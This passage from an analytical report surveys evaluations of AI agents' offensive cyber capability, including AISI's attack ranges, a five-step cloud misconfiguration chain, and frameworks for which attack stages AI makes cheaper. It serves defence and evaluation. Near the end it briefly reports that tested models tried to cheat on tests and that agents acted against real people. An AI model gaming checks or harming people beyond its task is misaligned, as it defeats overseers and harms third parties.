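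Agents also get further when they can use more tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million increased completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 9.8 steps to about 16. The relationship is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. An attacker can pay for this improvement without needing extra skill.

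At that rate, though, Opus 4.6 would have needed tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps on average, and better models reached that point much sooner. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. If an agent fails on a small budget, the company testing it has therefore learned little about what a better-funded attacker could do with the same model.

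### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It took over the network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. How useful those steps would be to an attacker depends on what they expose, which the step count doesn't measure.

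Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which test skills in isolation. Its success rate on the range was lower, which is consistent with a long sequence of steps often failing even if each step usually works.

AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three completions and six could be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

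Two ranges are also a small sample of the networks an attacker might meet. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 automatically generated ranges and found that they were substantially better at breaking in than at continuing through several machines, which agrees with the Stanford observations. Later models have narrowed this gap. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its multi-step scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra.

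### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

The Last Ones was easier than many real targets because it had a planted route and weak defences. AISI tried to correct both in Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range over five months with SpecterOps, the security company where Van Tuyl works. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

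AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research part of the network but did not tell them how.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but that would still be more than enough for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

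This is strong evidence that an agent no longer needs a person to chain attack steps once someone has given it a goal and access to the network. Nobody had planned a route for the agents to follow. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* that the agents formed hypotheses, tested them, and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

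It is less clear how well agents can carry out the first stage of an attack. An error in the range's set-up let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone never got past the outer zone, although it ran on a different model. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what agents can do inside a network than of how they get in.

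AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could make them do. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware without planted flaws, and the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category.

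### A five-step attack on AISI's own platform

AISI has also used agents to look for flaws in the cloud platform where its researchers work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a test copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the live version but no real data.

The engineers began with a threat model, as a red team would. Their imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to gain extra permissions, read other researchers' data or steal login details. One AI model found a way to do this by chaining five independent steps, using less than £150 of tokens. The attack let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The live platform had the same weakness,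 which AISI has since fixed.

The £150 doesn't include the work people did. They chose the target, the attacker and the goals, and checked the models' findings against the code and the running system. They also tried three ways of using the models, each with a different division of labour.

| Method | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | Started the review, then sorted through the reports | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them overstated or not exploitable |
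| An agent probes the running platform alone | Built the test and set the goal | Found the misconfiguration behind the five-step attack |
| A security researcher directs the model | Approved every action and pursued the best leads by hand | Also found that misconfiguration |

The agent working alone found the same misconfiguration as the one under close direction, so approving each action wasn't essential to finding it. Choosing a sensible attacker and goal may have mattered more, but AISI didn't test an agent without them. AISI also doesn't say how many attempts failed, but all the models' work during the exercise cost less than £1,000, so the failed attempts can't have cost much.

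Reviewing the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. Experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered, because some described deliberate design choices and others problems that other code already prevented. The exercise suggests that an AI model that only reads code can misjudge severity much as a vulnerability scanner does, and that requiring it to make an attack work prevents some of these mistakes.

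### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker must both find and exploit weaknesses, and a model may improve more at one than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, found a clear advance only in exploitation.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AISI's ranges are among the tests that contributed most to the jump, so Epoch AI's findings are not independent of AISI's.

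The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, published high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so companies may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

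Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to the model, reported that it could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair. Both companies are Anthropic partners, and Epoch AI gives no counts, so the reports don't show how often such chains occur.

A model that is better only at exploiting flaws can make known minor flaws more dangerous, even if it finds no new ones. A company that postponed fixing minor flaws should therefore reconsider the delay.

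### Which stages become cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is AI causing a "cost collapse" in attack stages that used to require a lot of time or skill. They propose testing models on the stages that are most demanding for attackers.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks among the stages of the kill chain by Hutchins and colleagues. They asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

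| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |

These shares add up to 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as averages over only the attacks in which each stage was a bottleneck, but that can't be right, because some are well below 10%.

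The table shows where AI could save attackers the most, but it doesn't measure actual savings. If AI made weaponization 90% cheaper and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about a third less. Making the whole attack 90% cheaper would require large savings at almost every stage. An agent that can carry out a complete chain is therefore a bigger change than one that excels at a single step.

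Epoch AI found the clearest progress in turning flaws into working attacks, which is part of weaponization. AISI's ranges, however, leave out much of the work of researching a target organisation and getting the first foothold. The 13 attacks were also exceptionally damaging. In the large data breaches, which most closely match the fraud ring's attack on the retailer, costs were spread more evenly across the stages, so cheaper weaponization alone might help the ring less.

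The framework's own test results are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges and often failed because it made small errors in commands or repeated the same approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale, but the Zero Energy results go well beyond that.

### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. The lack of active defenders matters more for long chains. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of catching each of 32 steps, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed only about 19% of the time.

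Real defenders may do better or worse than that. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal. Someone would then have had to act on the warning, and an attack that takes five to 15 hours can begin after staff go home and finish before they return.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to these tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) argues that test networks that don't respond to attacks offer less and less resistance to the best attackers, and proposes using AI agents as defenders. Better models would then help both sides, so a stronger model wouldn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

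Ranges also take less time to complete than real operations. A real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, while AISI estimates 14 or 20 hours for The Last Ones.

In all of AISI's tests, people chose the goal. The tests therefore provide limited evidence about whether AI can replace a red team, which has to decide which attackers and harms a company should worry about. The limitation matters little for assessing the threat from criminals who use AI, because a fraud ring, for example, already knows that it wants customer records. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also emphasises people's role in directing these models and checking their results.

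People also have to set limits on AI agents. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to break the rules of a test, and its *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations. Both support Yu and colleagues' advice to enforce rules of engagement by technical means.

The designers of a range decide in advance what counts as success, and they choose a technical goal, such as control of a network. The retailer might be harmed far more by an attacker reading its customer database through an ordinary account than by one taking over a server that holds only public help articles. An agent might recognize this if someone explained the business to it, but AISI's ranges don't test that. They also simulate ordinary company and industrial networks, so they don't show whether an agent could work out the fraud ring's attack on the retailer's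 assistant.
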